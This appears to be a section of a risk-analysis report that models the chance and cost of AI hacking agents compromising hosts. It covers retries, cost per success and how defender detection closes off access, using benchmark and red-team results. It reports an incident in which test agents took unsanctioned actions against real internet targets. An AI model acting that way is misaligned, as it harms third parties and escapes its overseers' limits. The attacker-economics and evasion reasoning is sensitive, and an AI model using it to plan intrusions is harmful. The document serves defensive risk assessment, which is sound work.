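AgentCyberRange, the Fudan University benchmark from June 2026, reports both the average and the cumulative results of three attempts at each task, which is enough to check the retry formula on hacking tasks.

Six security specialists built its two sets of tasks. The first set covers 110 web vulnerabilities, of which 56 were already public and 18 were previously undisclosed. The researchers planted the other 36 in places an agent reaches only by exploring the application. The second set, which Liu and colleagues call post-exploitation, gives an agent the address of one or more entry points and asks it to take over as many machines as possible in a simulated company network. Each network has 15 to 23 machines, of which three to six are on the intended path and the rest are decoys.

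Some networks have defenses, including honeypots (fake services meant to expose intruders), antivirus software, machines that restart periodically, and in some cases an AI defender that watches for suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. Agents repeatedly set off the honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which might have ended the campaign in a real company. They also spent many steps on machines that had no exploitable weakness.

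The reset assumption holds because the benchmark's software gives each run its own workspace and a separate copy of the target, and cleans up afterwards. The software also checks results itself instead of relying on the agent's report. On the web tasks, an agent has to demonstrate a real effect at the right location in the application. On the networks, it has to leave a file on the machine, in a protected directory if the task requires full control. Agents sometimes found real vulnerabilities that weren't on the list, including a previously unknown one in the popular program ComfyUI, but received no credit for them.

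The next table compares the pass@3 predicted by the retry formula with the true pass@3, which Liu and colleagues call "Pass@3 (Max)", for agents that received no hints. The predictions use each model's single-attempt average, which is misleadingly named "Pass@3 (Avg.)".

| Model | Web: one attempt | Web: predicted after three | Web: observed | Networks: one attempt | Networks: predicted after three | Networks: observed |
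|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 41% | 28% | 31.7% | 68% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 38% | 26% | 15.0% | 39% | 22% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 33% | 21% | 13.0% | 34% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 23% | 15% | 11.4% | 30% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 23% | 18% | 12.2% | 32% | 20% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 9% | 8% | 5.7% | 16% | 12% |

The formula overestimates in all twelve comparisons, by as much as 24 percentage points. It comes closest for Kimi-2.6 on the web tasks, where the model succeeded so rarely that it seldom exploited the same vulnerability twice in three attempts.

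Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 found 31 vulnerabilities on the web tasks, 17 of them in at least two of the three runs. Its 16.1% average corresponds to 53 successes in 330 chances, so it must have found 79 vulnerabilities in no run, 14 in one, 12 in two and 5 in all three. If every vulnerability had the same 16.1% chance of being found in each run, the expected numbers would be about 65, 37, 7 and fewer than one. The agent therefore tended to find and miss the same vulnerabilities from run to run.

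Two simple models fit these counts about equally well. In one, each attempt has a 50% chance of success on 32% of the vulnerabilities and no chance on the rest. In the other, the chance of success per attempt varies across vulnerabilities according to a beta distribution with $a = 0.20$ and $b = 1.03$.

| Attempts | Same chance everywhere | 32% at one-half, rest at zero | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
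| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 (observed: 28%) | 41% | 28% | 28% |
| 10 | 83% | 32% | 42% |
| 30 | over 99% | 32% | 53% |

Three attempts per task are too few to choose between 32% and 53%. Singh and Singh give the widest possible range. If a share $q$ of tasks remains unsolved after $n$ attempts, the share unsolved after $k$ attempts lies between $q^{k/n}$ and $q$. Here 72% of the vulnerabilities remained unexploited after three attempts, so even if that figure were exact, pass@30 could be anywhere from 28% to 96%. The detailed counts narrow this range somewhat. The two models give similar estimates for the next attempt. If GPT-5.5 has failed three times on a vulnerability, the chance that a fourth attempt succeeds is 3% under one model and 5% under the other, compared with 16% for a first attempt.

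On the networks, both of GPT-5.5's figures would result if 45% of the scored machines each had a 70% chance of being compromised per attempt and the others had none. The scores evidently leave out the decoys, since 31.7% of all 156 machines would be 49, and only 43 lie on the intended paths. If no decoy can be compromised, GPT-5.5 took over about 9% of all the machines per attempt and 12% after three attempts, while the formula would predict 24% after three. Adding invulnerable machines to a population increases the formula's relative error.

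These comparisons are imperfect tests of the formula because results on different tasks are linked. Each web task is one vulnerability, but a single run searches for all of an application's vulnerabilities, so a bad run can miss several. In the networks, an agent that fails on an early machine may never reach the later ones. Both effects make the results noisier than the number of tasks suggests. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for five vulnerabilities being found in every run when equal difficulty would predict less than one.

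A low $p_i$ can also rise when the attacker learns more about the target. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 35% for vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page to 11% for those six away, which suggests that it had trouble finding the vulnerable pages. When Liu and colleagues told it which pages were vulnerable, its average success rate in a single attempt rose to 32%, higher than the 28% it had reached in three attempts without the hint. On the networks, one attempt with detailed hints also did slightly better than three without any (46% against 44%). An attacker who gets such information by other means can therefore move $p_i$ away from zero for many targets, which repeated attempts alone would not do.

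Some failures are due to chance. In one run on the first network, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable service with an existing tool and failed, but in another run it wrote its own program for the attack and got in.

### Four hundred runs against one machine

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran each of four models 100 times against the same server, which had three deliberately weak services. The models were older or smaller ones even for March 2026. Each run could last up to 25 steps, and full success meant exploiting all three services.

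| Model | All three services | At least one service | Valid remote login | Runs cut off by service errors | Distinct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 92 | 92 | 0 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 69 | 63 | 39 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 100 | 83 | 0 | 98 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 79 | 42 | 0 | 69 |

For a server's owner, the login column is a closer measure of compromise than the first column. By that measure, GPT-4o-mini moves ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.

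The retry formula works best for a single host with a known weakness, where it predicts that repeated attempts help. Even the weakest model, with a 25% rate of full success per attempt, would have about a 94% chance of at least one full success in ten independent attempts. It typically failed by declaring that it had finished before it had tried everything, which happened in 52 runs, and restarting the agent is an obvious remedy. Gemini stopped early in eight runs after a first scan suggested that the server was offline, and another attempt would probably have fixed that too.

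Claude's results show why repeated attempts shouldn't be assumed to be independent. Anthropic's service was overloaded during the seven hours of testing, and 91 of 1,135 calls to the model failed. Erdem's software didn't retry those calls, so they cut 39 runs short. All 58 runs without such an error succeeded completely, so the 61% rate understates how reliably Claude succeeds when its connection works. The failures were also clustered in time. On one of the three services, Claude succeeded in 84% of the first 50 runs and 54% of the last 50.

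The standard estimator doesn't account for this clustering. For 61 successes in 100 runs, it gives a pass@3 of 94%, because it draws groups of three from across the whole seven hours. An attacker who made three attempts in quick succession during the overload could easily have failed every time. Erdem found no significant trend over time for the other three models, which is consistent with independence but doesn't prove it.

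The variety of strategies is limited evidence that runs are independent, because runs can take different routes and still fail for the same reason. Erdem defined a strategy as the order in which a run went through the phases of an attack. GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different orders in 100 runs but completed the attack far less often than Gemini, which followed 48. Claude's figure of 28 isn't comparable with the others, since its runs used a setting that makes a model's choices more random. Many of the identical sequences also came from runs that the overload had stopped at the same point.

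The runs also didn't start from an entirely clean state. Erdem rebuilt the server for each batch, not each run, and 398 of the 400 runs reused results that one tool had saved. He estimates that reusing them shortened each run by 5 to 30 seconds and did not change the number of steps.

With only one target, the study can't measure how much success rates vary between targets. A hundred runs estimate $p_i$ for this server to within about 10 percentage points, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about the success rate on the next server.

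### When another attempt adds little

On a given host, attempt number $k+1$ raises the chance of compromise by $p_i(1-p_i)^k$, the chance that it succeeds after all the earlier ones fail. A second attempt adds 25 percentage points if $p_i$ is 50%, but fewer than 5 if $p_i$ is 95% and about 1 if it is 1%. The gain is greatest when $p_i = 1/(k+1)$, so the tenth attempt adds the most on hosts where roughly one attempt in ten succeeds.

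When $p_i$ is close to 1, retries add almost nothing. Claude Opus 4 got root on the first Palisade target in every attempt, so retries could not improve its record. When $p_i$ is small, the risk depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. The chance of compromise is roughly $k \times p_i$ while that product stays well below 1. A host with $p_i = 0.1\%$ has about a 1% chance of being compromised within ten attempts and about a 95% chance within 3,000, provided that the attacker can pay for that many and nobody cuts off access first. If $p_i = 0$, no number of attempts will succeed.

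Agents often succeed at a given task almost every time or almost never, so an average success rate can hide which tasks retries help with. Li and colleagues gave agents 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks. The open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 52% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would almost certainly have solved all of them at least once and none of them all 20 times. Instead, it solved 89% at least once and about 11% every time.

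Training can raise a model's average success rate without enabling it to do new tasks. Li and colleagues trained a version of the same model that succeeded in 61% of single attempts. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions, the difference was no longer statistically significant at five attempts per task, and at twenty it had almost vanished. The training had mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do. If hacking agents improve in the same way, a higher per-attempt success rate would mean they need fewer attempts to compromise hosts they could already compromise, but would barely change $v$.

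## What a failed attempt costs

The retry formula doesn't account for the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker spends money on every failed attempt and may also lose access to the host. The attacker's budget limits how many attempts a campaign can include, and cheaper models raise that limit. Losing access can end a campaign at the first failure, however much money the attacker has left.

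### Expected cost per success

The expected cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If one attempt costs $C$ on average and succeeds with probability $p$, this is

$$\text{expected cost per success} = \frac{C}{p}$$

Irregular proposed reporting cost per success alongside success rates, and calculated it for two of its own challenges using a leading model of late 2025. In the first, the model had to find and exploit an incorrectly used encryption scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. In the second, it had to move between machines in a network and exploit an already published flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. Part of the difference in cost comes from the step limits, which were 100 per run in the first challenge and 1,000 in the second.

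Nearly all of that money goes on failed runs. In the second challenge, a successful run cost $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run can continue to the limit. The published figures imply that a failed run cost about $41.60 and that there were 23 failures for every success. A lower limit might therefore have made each success much cheaper. If no successful run cost more than $15, stopping every run at $15 would have cut the cost per success from $965 to about $350. The $15 is an illustration, since Irregular gives only the average cost of a success, but a real attacker would have good reason to look for the best stopping point.

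The expected cost is also an average over many campaigns, and a single campaign can cost more. At a 1.7% success rate, someone who spends $224 on the first challenge has about a 63% chance of having solved it. Reaching a 95% chance takes 175 attempts, or about $670.

The estimate can be unreliable when successes are rare. A rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 runs. If it did, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.7% to 20%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from $200 to $5,400.

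### When a challenge is "practically solved"

Irregular points out that an attacker who pays $1 an attempt and has a 1% success rate can expect to succeed for $100, which many criminals can afford. It argues that when a small chance of success comes at a manageable cost, the challenge "should be treated as practically solved." Testers usually make only a few dozen or a hundred attempts, so the same 1% looks to them like inability. But a model that fails 98 times in 100 may have the ability and show it inconsistently, whereas a person who failed an exam that often probably wouldn't know the subject. If so, the main obstacle is the cost of running the model again.

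On this view, the step from 0% to 1% matters a great deal because a task with no known price becomes one that takes about a hundred attempts per success. Irregular wants testers who report that a model never solved a task to say how much they spent before stopping, because $10,000 without a success means something very different from $2 without one. A standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ failures and no successes, so the cost per success is probably at least a third of the total spent, or about $3,300 in the first case and 67 cents in the second.

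The argument applies to attackers who will take any victim, not to groups after one specific system. It also assumes that attackers face little punishment for failing and that defenders struggle to pick attacks out of a mass of harmless traffic. Irregular admits other limits. A skilled group may have cheaper tools than the tester, and a novice who can't reproduce the tester's harness will pay more per success. Prices also fall, so a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Monitoring and active defences on a live system change both the cost and the chance of success.

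The late-2025 price is already out of date. The average success rate on CyScenarioBench, one of Irregular's test suites, rose from 27% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through AISI's Zero Energy network cost an estimated $50, with no security team watching.

If every scenario in CyScenarioBench had the average success rate, the newer model would need 1.7 attempts per success instead of 3.7. But the scenarios surely differ in difficulty, so dividing 1 by the average rate doesn't give the number of attempts needed to solve each one.

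### Why persistence can cost without limit

The $965 is the price of one repeatable task that the model has already shown it can do. An attacker facing an unfamiliar host doesn't know $p_i$, and if the host has no usable weakness, every attempt wastes money. So if even a small share of hosts is invulnerable, the expected cost of attacking a randomly chosen host until an attempt succeeds is infinite.

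The same can happen when every host is vulnerable in principle. The expected cost of persisting on host $i$ is $C/p_i$, and its average over a population is $C \times \mathbb{E}[1/p_i]$, which is never less than $C/\mathbb{E}[p_i]$ and can be far more. For the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p_i}\right] = \frac{a+b-1}{a-1} \quad \text{if } a > 1$$

and the average is infinite if $a$ is 1 or less. A few hosts with tiny values of $p_i$ then take so many attempts that they swamp the rest. This isn't an exotic case. The beta distribution that fits GPT-5.5's results on the AgentCyberRange web tasks has $a = 0.20$, well inside the range where the cost of persistence has no limit.

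An attacker can avoid this by giving up after $k$ attempts on a host and moving to another. The cost per success is then finite but depends on $k$. The table gives the expected number of attempts per compromised host for the three populations from the discussion of repeated attempts, each with an average success rate of 20%.

| Attempts before giving up | Every host at 20% | Half at 40%, half at zero | Beta, $a=0.5$, $b=2$ |
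|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.6 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 103 | 27 |
| No limit | 5 | infinite | infinite |

With one attempt per host, all three populations give the same cost per compromise, which a tester calculates by dividing the cost of an attempt by the average success rate. This figure is right for an attacker who tries each host once, but it can be wrong by any factor for one who keeps trying a particular host. An attacker with plenty of other hosts to try therefore does better to give up early on each one.

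### When failures close off access

Suppose now that money is no obstacle, but each failed attempt ends the campaign with the closing probability $d$. On a host where one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the campaign can go three ways at each attempt. It succeeds with probability $p$. It fails and loses access with probability $(1-p)d$. Or it fails without consequence, with probability $(1-p)(1-d)$, and the attacker is back at the start. If $W$ is the chance of ever succeeding, then

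$$W = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,W$$

and solving for $W$ gives

$$W = \frac{p}{p + d - pd}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $d = 0.2$, this is $0.1/0.28$, or 36%. If failures had no consequences, the same attacker would be certain to succeed eventually.

An attacker who can afford at most $k$ attempts has a somewhat lower chance:

$$W_k = \frac{p\left[1 - \big((1-p)(1-d)\big)^k\right]}{p + d - pd}$$

Setting $d = 0$ gives the retry formula, and setting $d = 1$ allows only one attempt. In the example, the probability of compromise is 22% with three attempts and 34% with ten, compared with 27% and 65% when $d = 0$. Allowing more than ten attempts adds almost nothing, because the campaign lasts 3.6 attempts on average and has nearly always ended by the tenth.

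The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. Dividing the chance of ever succeeding by the chance of never succeeding gives

$$\frac{W}{1-W} = \frac{1}{d} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

so the odds for the whole campaign are the odds for one attempt divided by $d$. A closing probability of 20% multiplies them by five, and one of 1% multiplies them by a hundred. When $p$ is small, the campaign is more likely to succeed than fail only if $d$ is roughly below $p$.

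| Chance of success per attempt | $d$ = 1% | $d$ = 5% | $d$ = 20% | $d$ = 50% | $d$ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% | 67% | 50% |

Moving $d$ from 1% to 20% cuts the risk by a factor of ten in the first row but hardly changes it in the last. Detection after a failure protects a host much more against an agent that usually fails than against one that succeeds half the time.

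As with retries, estimating the rate for a population requires applying the formula to each host and then averaging the results. If half the hosts have $p_i = 40\%$ and the others have zero, and $d$ is 20%, the attacker eventually compromises 77% of the vulnerable half, or 38% of the whole population. Applying the formula to the average $p$ of 20% would give 56% for the whole population.

Suppose real hosts resembled Irregular's second challenge, with $p = 4.16\%$, and that $d$ was 5%. By the formula, an attacker would succeed on about 46% of hosts and spend an average of $449 on each, which comes to $965 per success, exactly as before. Closing reduces the number of successes and the money spent in the same proportion, so the cost per success doesn't change for an attacker with an endless supply of similar hosts. An attacker who needs one particular host would otherwise be certain to succeed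 eventually, but now has only about a 46% chance, and spending more can't raise it.

The formula assumes that $d$ stays the same from one failure to the next, but this is often untrue of real defences. A host that locks the attacker out after the third failure allows three attempts, which gives a 27% chance of compromise at $p = 10\%$. The owner may also fix the weakness during routine maintenance without noticing any attack, and an attacker who waits longer between attempts to avoid detection makes this more likely.

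### How one failure can spoil other attempts

If a failure on one host also closes others, the attacker no longer has an endless supply of similar hosts. An owner who detects an attacker can block the same address on every machine in the organisation. A software maker that learns of a flaw from a failed attack can repair it for all its customers, which lowers the exploitable share $v$. Organisations also warn each other. For example, WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, passed on the lessons of a simulated attack to other utilities two days after the government published them (*CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*, 2026).

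Detecting an attack where the agents are being run can end it against every target at once. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, which ended the activity against all the targets. AISI was willing to stop its own agents, and a company that serves a model could likewise stop a malicious customer's agents, but nobody is in that position when the attacker runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

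To see how much this matters, let $s$ be the chance that a failed attempt anywhere ends the attacker's work everywhere. If the attacker makes one attempt on each of a long series of hosts, the expected number of successes before the shutdown is

$$\frac{p}{s(1-p)}$$

With $p = 1\%$, the attacker compromises about ten hosts before a failed attempt ends the campaign if $s = 0.1\%$, but only about one if $s = 1\%$. An attacker can tolerate a 1% success rate only if a failure against one host doesn't jeopardize attempts against the others. Cheap attempts make mass attacks attractive, but they also produce the most failures for someone to notice.

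Shared consequences matter most when many hosts have the same flaw. An attacker with the only known way into a popular program could use it on thousands of hosts, but one careless failure might reveal it to the program's maker. That is a strong reason to make few attempts, even with a large budget.

### What tests show about the closing probability

Most tests of hacking agents can't measure $d$, because the testers restore the target after every attempt. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the difference between non-stateful and stateful environments. In a non-stateful environment, the attacker can return to the same starting point or use identical copies, as when analysing a file on the attacker's own computer. In a stateful environment, the effects of earlier attempts remain. The paper's example is a login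 page that locks an account after several failures.

Wei and colleagues set $k = 1$ for stateful environments, which assumes $d = 1$. That seems too strict, since a page that locks after several failures allows several tries. But they are right that an attacker would adapt by improving the agent elsewhere before attacking the real target. With eight hours on one high-end GPU, or the equivalent, they raised an open model's performance on puzzles from a high-school competition by more than 40% relative to its starting point. Of the five kinds of improvement they studied, resampling and revising the prompt after failures need a target that resets, but an attacker can retrain the model or redesign its workflow in advance.

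Money spent on practice can therefore partly make up for a limit on tries. At $d = 20\%$, practice that raised $p$ from 10% to 20% would raise the chance of ever succeeding from 36% to 56%. Practice helps only to the extent that the practice target resembles the real one.

Even realistic test networks have mostly omitted what determines $d$. In July 2026 AISI described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Agents set off warnings in the defended networks that Liu and colleagues built, but a warning doesn't prevent further attempts unless somebody acts on it. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of agents that simulate attacks for defenders, found that its agents left the kinds of traces that standard monitoring tools look for. It deferred to later work the question of how often those tools would raise a confident alert.

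One result suggests that some tools would not detect an agent's activity. AISI let agents search for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own systems, which had the same detection systems and defences as the real ones. AISI reports that one basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. For an organisation relying on that system alone, $d$ would have been close to zero, at least for activity of this kind.

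### The same attack on two organisations

The clearest evidence that $d$ varies between targets comes from human attackers. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of simulated attacks on a government body and a water utility. Its staff had attacked both at the same time, using nearly identical methods.

Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the team got onto three workstations at the water utility, and the defenders isolated them in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The team's follow-up attempts also failed. At the government body, security staff received low- and medium-severity alerts but never responded effectively. Thousands of false alarms, some rated more serious, had buried the real ones. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) adds that the body had several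 security teams who couldn't see each other's screens, and that in one case staff couldn't work out who owned a server and closed the alert as a false positive.

*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that both organisations eventually lost control of their central account systems and cloud environments. Detection still made a difference at the water utility. Its defenders noticed the team after the first three workstations, and insiders who knew of the exercise then gave the team the access it would have had if it had gone unnoticed. A real attacker would have had no such help and would have needed another way in. The defenders later caught the team again at the edge of the network that runs the utility's industrial equipment.

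For this kind of attack, $d$ was close to 0 at one organisation and probably close to 1 at the other. The evidence is thin, since the three workstations belong to a single campaign and both organisations had volunteered for the test. The defenders at the utility also reversed three small successes, which count as failures only if the goal is lasting control. An average $d$ of 50% would describe neither organisation. At $p = 10\%$, the attacker would eventually succeed at the first and have a 10% chance at the second, an average of 55%, whereas putting $d = 50\%$ into the formula gives 18%. Although averaging $p$ over different hosts overstates the risk, averaging $d$ understates it because the hosts where nobody responds contribute most of the compromises.

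### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) tested an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6. The defenders used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own equipment.

In hour-long sessions on two simple networks, an attacker facing no defender captured all 6 flags on one and 20 of 30 on the other. A defender on a single machine helped little, as the attacker still captured 4 of 6 flags and between 18 and 21 of 30. When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network. One defending agent with access to all 30 machines achieved this for as little as $1.31.

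Those zeros are weak evidence about $d$, because the defenders lowered $p$ by securing the machines before the attacker gained a foothold. On the larger network, they did this by making every server unreachable, which few businesses could accept. An estimate of real risk needs defenders who also keep the services running.

On two larger, professionally built networks, the defenders had more to do after the attack began. They had a 30-minute head start, full documentation and administrator passwords.

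| Network | Defender | First detection | Hosts compromised | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | none | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 2 hours | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | about 20 minutes | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Two organisations | None | none | 16, some beyond the original 15 | about 48 h in several sessions |
| Two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
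| Two organisations | alias2-mini | missed the actual route | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

The fifth row is an example of closing. The defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and by 48 minutes had blocked its address on both organisations' firewalls and on three mail servers. The attacker spent six more hours trying to get round the block and failed.

On the company network, detection didn't keep the attacker out. The Opus defender saw thousands of login attempts, blocked the attacker's address and changed passwords, but it left the monitoring system poorly secured, and the attacker won through that system. The campaign took three times as long and reached about half as many hosts. The smaller defender noticed the attacker much sooner but had no measurable effect, partly because it locked itself out four hours in. A detection rate is therefore only an upper limit on $d$. To estimate $d$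 from it, an analyst also needs to know how often detection leads to a response that works.

The Opus defender's zero in the second-to-last row is probably partly due to the network's existing protections, or to chance. In the last row, the smaller defender was watching the wrong part of the network, yet the attacker still compromised nothing, mainly because the outer machines already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. Even without any defender, the attacker's first session had taken just over four hours and reached only 3 of the 15 hosts.

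These results can't be used to estimate $d$, because most conditions were run only once. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report times to detection and final outcomes, but they don't count the many small failures within a session of several hours as separate attempts. Measuring $d$ would take many attempts on a defended host that testers don't reset, with a record of how many failed and how many of those failures ended access. Even if none of thirty failures ended access, $d$ could still be as high as about 10%. At $p = 10\%$, the chance of compromise could then be anywhere from 53% to near-certain.

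### Who runs out of money and who runs out of tries

An attacker is limited by how many attempts they can afford and by how many failures they can make before the defences close off access, which is about $1/d$ on average. The smaller number sets the practical limit. At Irregular's $40.18 a run, $1,000 buys 24 attempts, so lost access is the tighter limit if $d$ is above about 4%. At $3.81 a run, $1,000 buys 262 attempts, and the threshold falls to about 0.4%.

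Money is the main limit for criminals who will accept any of many similar hosts, provided that failures on one host don't alert the defenders of the others. It is also the main limit for attackers with a specific target whose owner never responds, as at the government body in CISA's exercise, and for any work an attacker can do on a private copy of the target. Expected cost per success is a good guide for these attackers, as long as they give up early on hosts that may be invulnerable.

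The number of attempts limits a state-backed group that wants access to one closely monitored system, and any attacker whose method would lose its value once a defender saw it. It also limits mass attackers when a single failure can lead to the loss of many hosts through a provider, a software maker or a shared warning.

As attempts get cheaper, more attackers fall into the second group. If the price of an attempt drops by a factor of ten, the same budget buys ten times as many, and lost access becomes the tighter limit at a closing probability one-tenth as high. The risk to a particular host then depends less on the price of running a model, which testers can measure easily, and more on $d$, for which nobody has yet published a good estimate.

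## From test machines to real machines

Calculating the risk to a real host requires both the closing probability and $p_i$, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Testers measure $p_i$ on machines they have prepared themselves. Even if a real host has a weakness the agent could use, an attempt may be much less likely to succeed there than on a test machine, because the weakness is harder to find. It may also be more likely to succeed than in testing, because testers often stop their agents early or run them in a poor harness.

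### The Zero Energy results

AISI's Zero Energy range is closer to a real target than most tests. It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and its builders did not deliberately leave a route through it. The agents were given only the general goal of breaking into the company's network.

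| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Thesis9, the medians from Constantin, and the result for GPT-5.6 Sol from AISI itself. The perfect scores omit only a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, which an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short. Leaving it out seems fair, and counting it as a failure would change little, giving 11 of 12, or 92%, with a 95% interval from about 62% to nearly 100%.

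GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve cost $168, more than three times as much as its quickest, which cost $50. Since no run failed, the expected cost per success is the average cost of a run. That is probably close to the median, though a few very long runs could raise it well above that.

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, which one model always got through and the other never did, is surprising because the two had similar scores on short tasks. On Irregular's individual challenges, Sol averaged 94% in network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while Astra averaged 100% in both.

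Part of the explanation may be that small failure rates compound. If an attack needed twenty steps and a model managed each one 94% of the time, it would complete all twenty only 29% of the time. At 85% per step, it would complete them 4% of the time. According to AISI, the Astra models also worked in a way it had not seen from any model in its ranges before, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. Whatever the causes, a success rate on short tasks is a poor substitute for $p_i$ when the real target requires a long attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, succeeded in 73% of attempts at AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, but its first version completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts.

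### What makes test rates too high

Most tests use planted weaknesses. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026), for example, uses 20 small, deliberately vulnerable servers with one main weakness each. Planted weaknesses are probably easier to find than real ones, because a test designer has to make sure the target can be solved, while the owner of a real server has often already fixed the weaknesses that were easy to find.

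Zero Energy avoids this problem, but it has another. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but AISI acknowledges that they effectively began as if an attacker already had a foothold inside the network. For an attacker starting outside,

$$P(\text{network falls}) = P(\text{foothold}) \times P(\text{network falls} \mid \text{foothold})$$

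and the twelve successes are evidence only about the last factor. If an outside attacker gained a foothold 30% of the time, a perfect score from there would give 30% overall. The 30% is invented, because the test did not measure it. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to respond to what they detected. The median run took 15 hours, which would give defenders a long time to react. The water utility in CISA's exercise isolated the first workstations within 20 minutes. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, had already criticized capture-the-flag tests for representing defensive monitoring poorly, as well as for their lack of realism and limited complexity. AISI's ranges have since become far more realistic, but we still can't tell from the twelve successes whether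 the model could have avoided detection.

This omission may favour the newer models. GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, but not noticeably better at staying hidden: it scored 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, and Sol scored 51%. Against a network whose defenders respond, Astra's advantage could therefore be smaller than Zero Energy suggests.

The 12 of 12 result is also much too high for anyone who cannot get round the models' cyber safeguards, because AISI switched them off. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and only approved security users can access the more permissive version. That barrier may not last long. 陈 (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, reports that the NCSC thinks freely downloadable models, whose safeguards users may be able to remove, will probably have similar abilities by 2027.

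### What makes test rates too low

Budgets are the simplest reason. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* counts an attempt as a failure once it has cost more than $3. That limit is sensible for short puzzles, but it would have made every successful Zero Energy run a failure, since the cheapest cost about $50. Time limits would also have lowered scores. The median solve by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, so if AISI had stopped each run after 15 hours, its score would have been 6 of 12 at best. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have scored at most 5 of 11. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

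A capable model can perform poorly in a weak harness. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested the same model, GPT-5, in several harnesses on a university's live network and scored the vulnerabilities it reported. GPT-5 earned 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex, and 19.4 in CyAgent, an older and simpler harness. Codex reported that it had finished within 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept running for the full ten hours counted in the evaluation.

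On the Cybench puzzles, the choice of harness made almost no difference. GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, and Lin and colleagues attributed the gap to chance. A tester who compared the harnesses only on puzzles would have concluded that either would do. The understatement from a weak harness therefore varies with the task, so an analyst can't measure it on an easy test and apply the same percentage to real networks.

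Test networks can also offer fewer ways in than real ones. Lin and colleagues write that real breaches usually come from attackers reusing stolen passwords, deceiving users, chaining configuration mistakes together or exploiting unpatched software. Zero Energy had no real users or cloud systems, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. AISI points out that the small size meant fewer routes to find but also less to search. The models also had no internet access, so unlike a real attacker, they could not look anything up.

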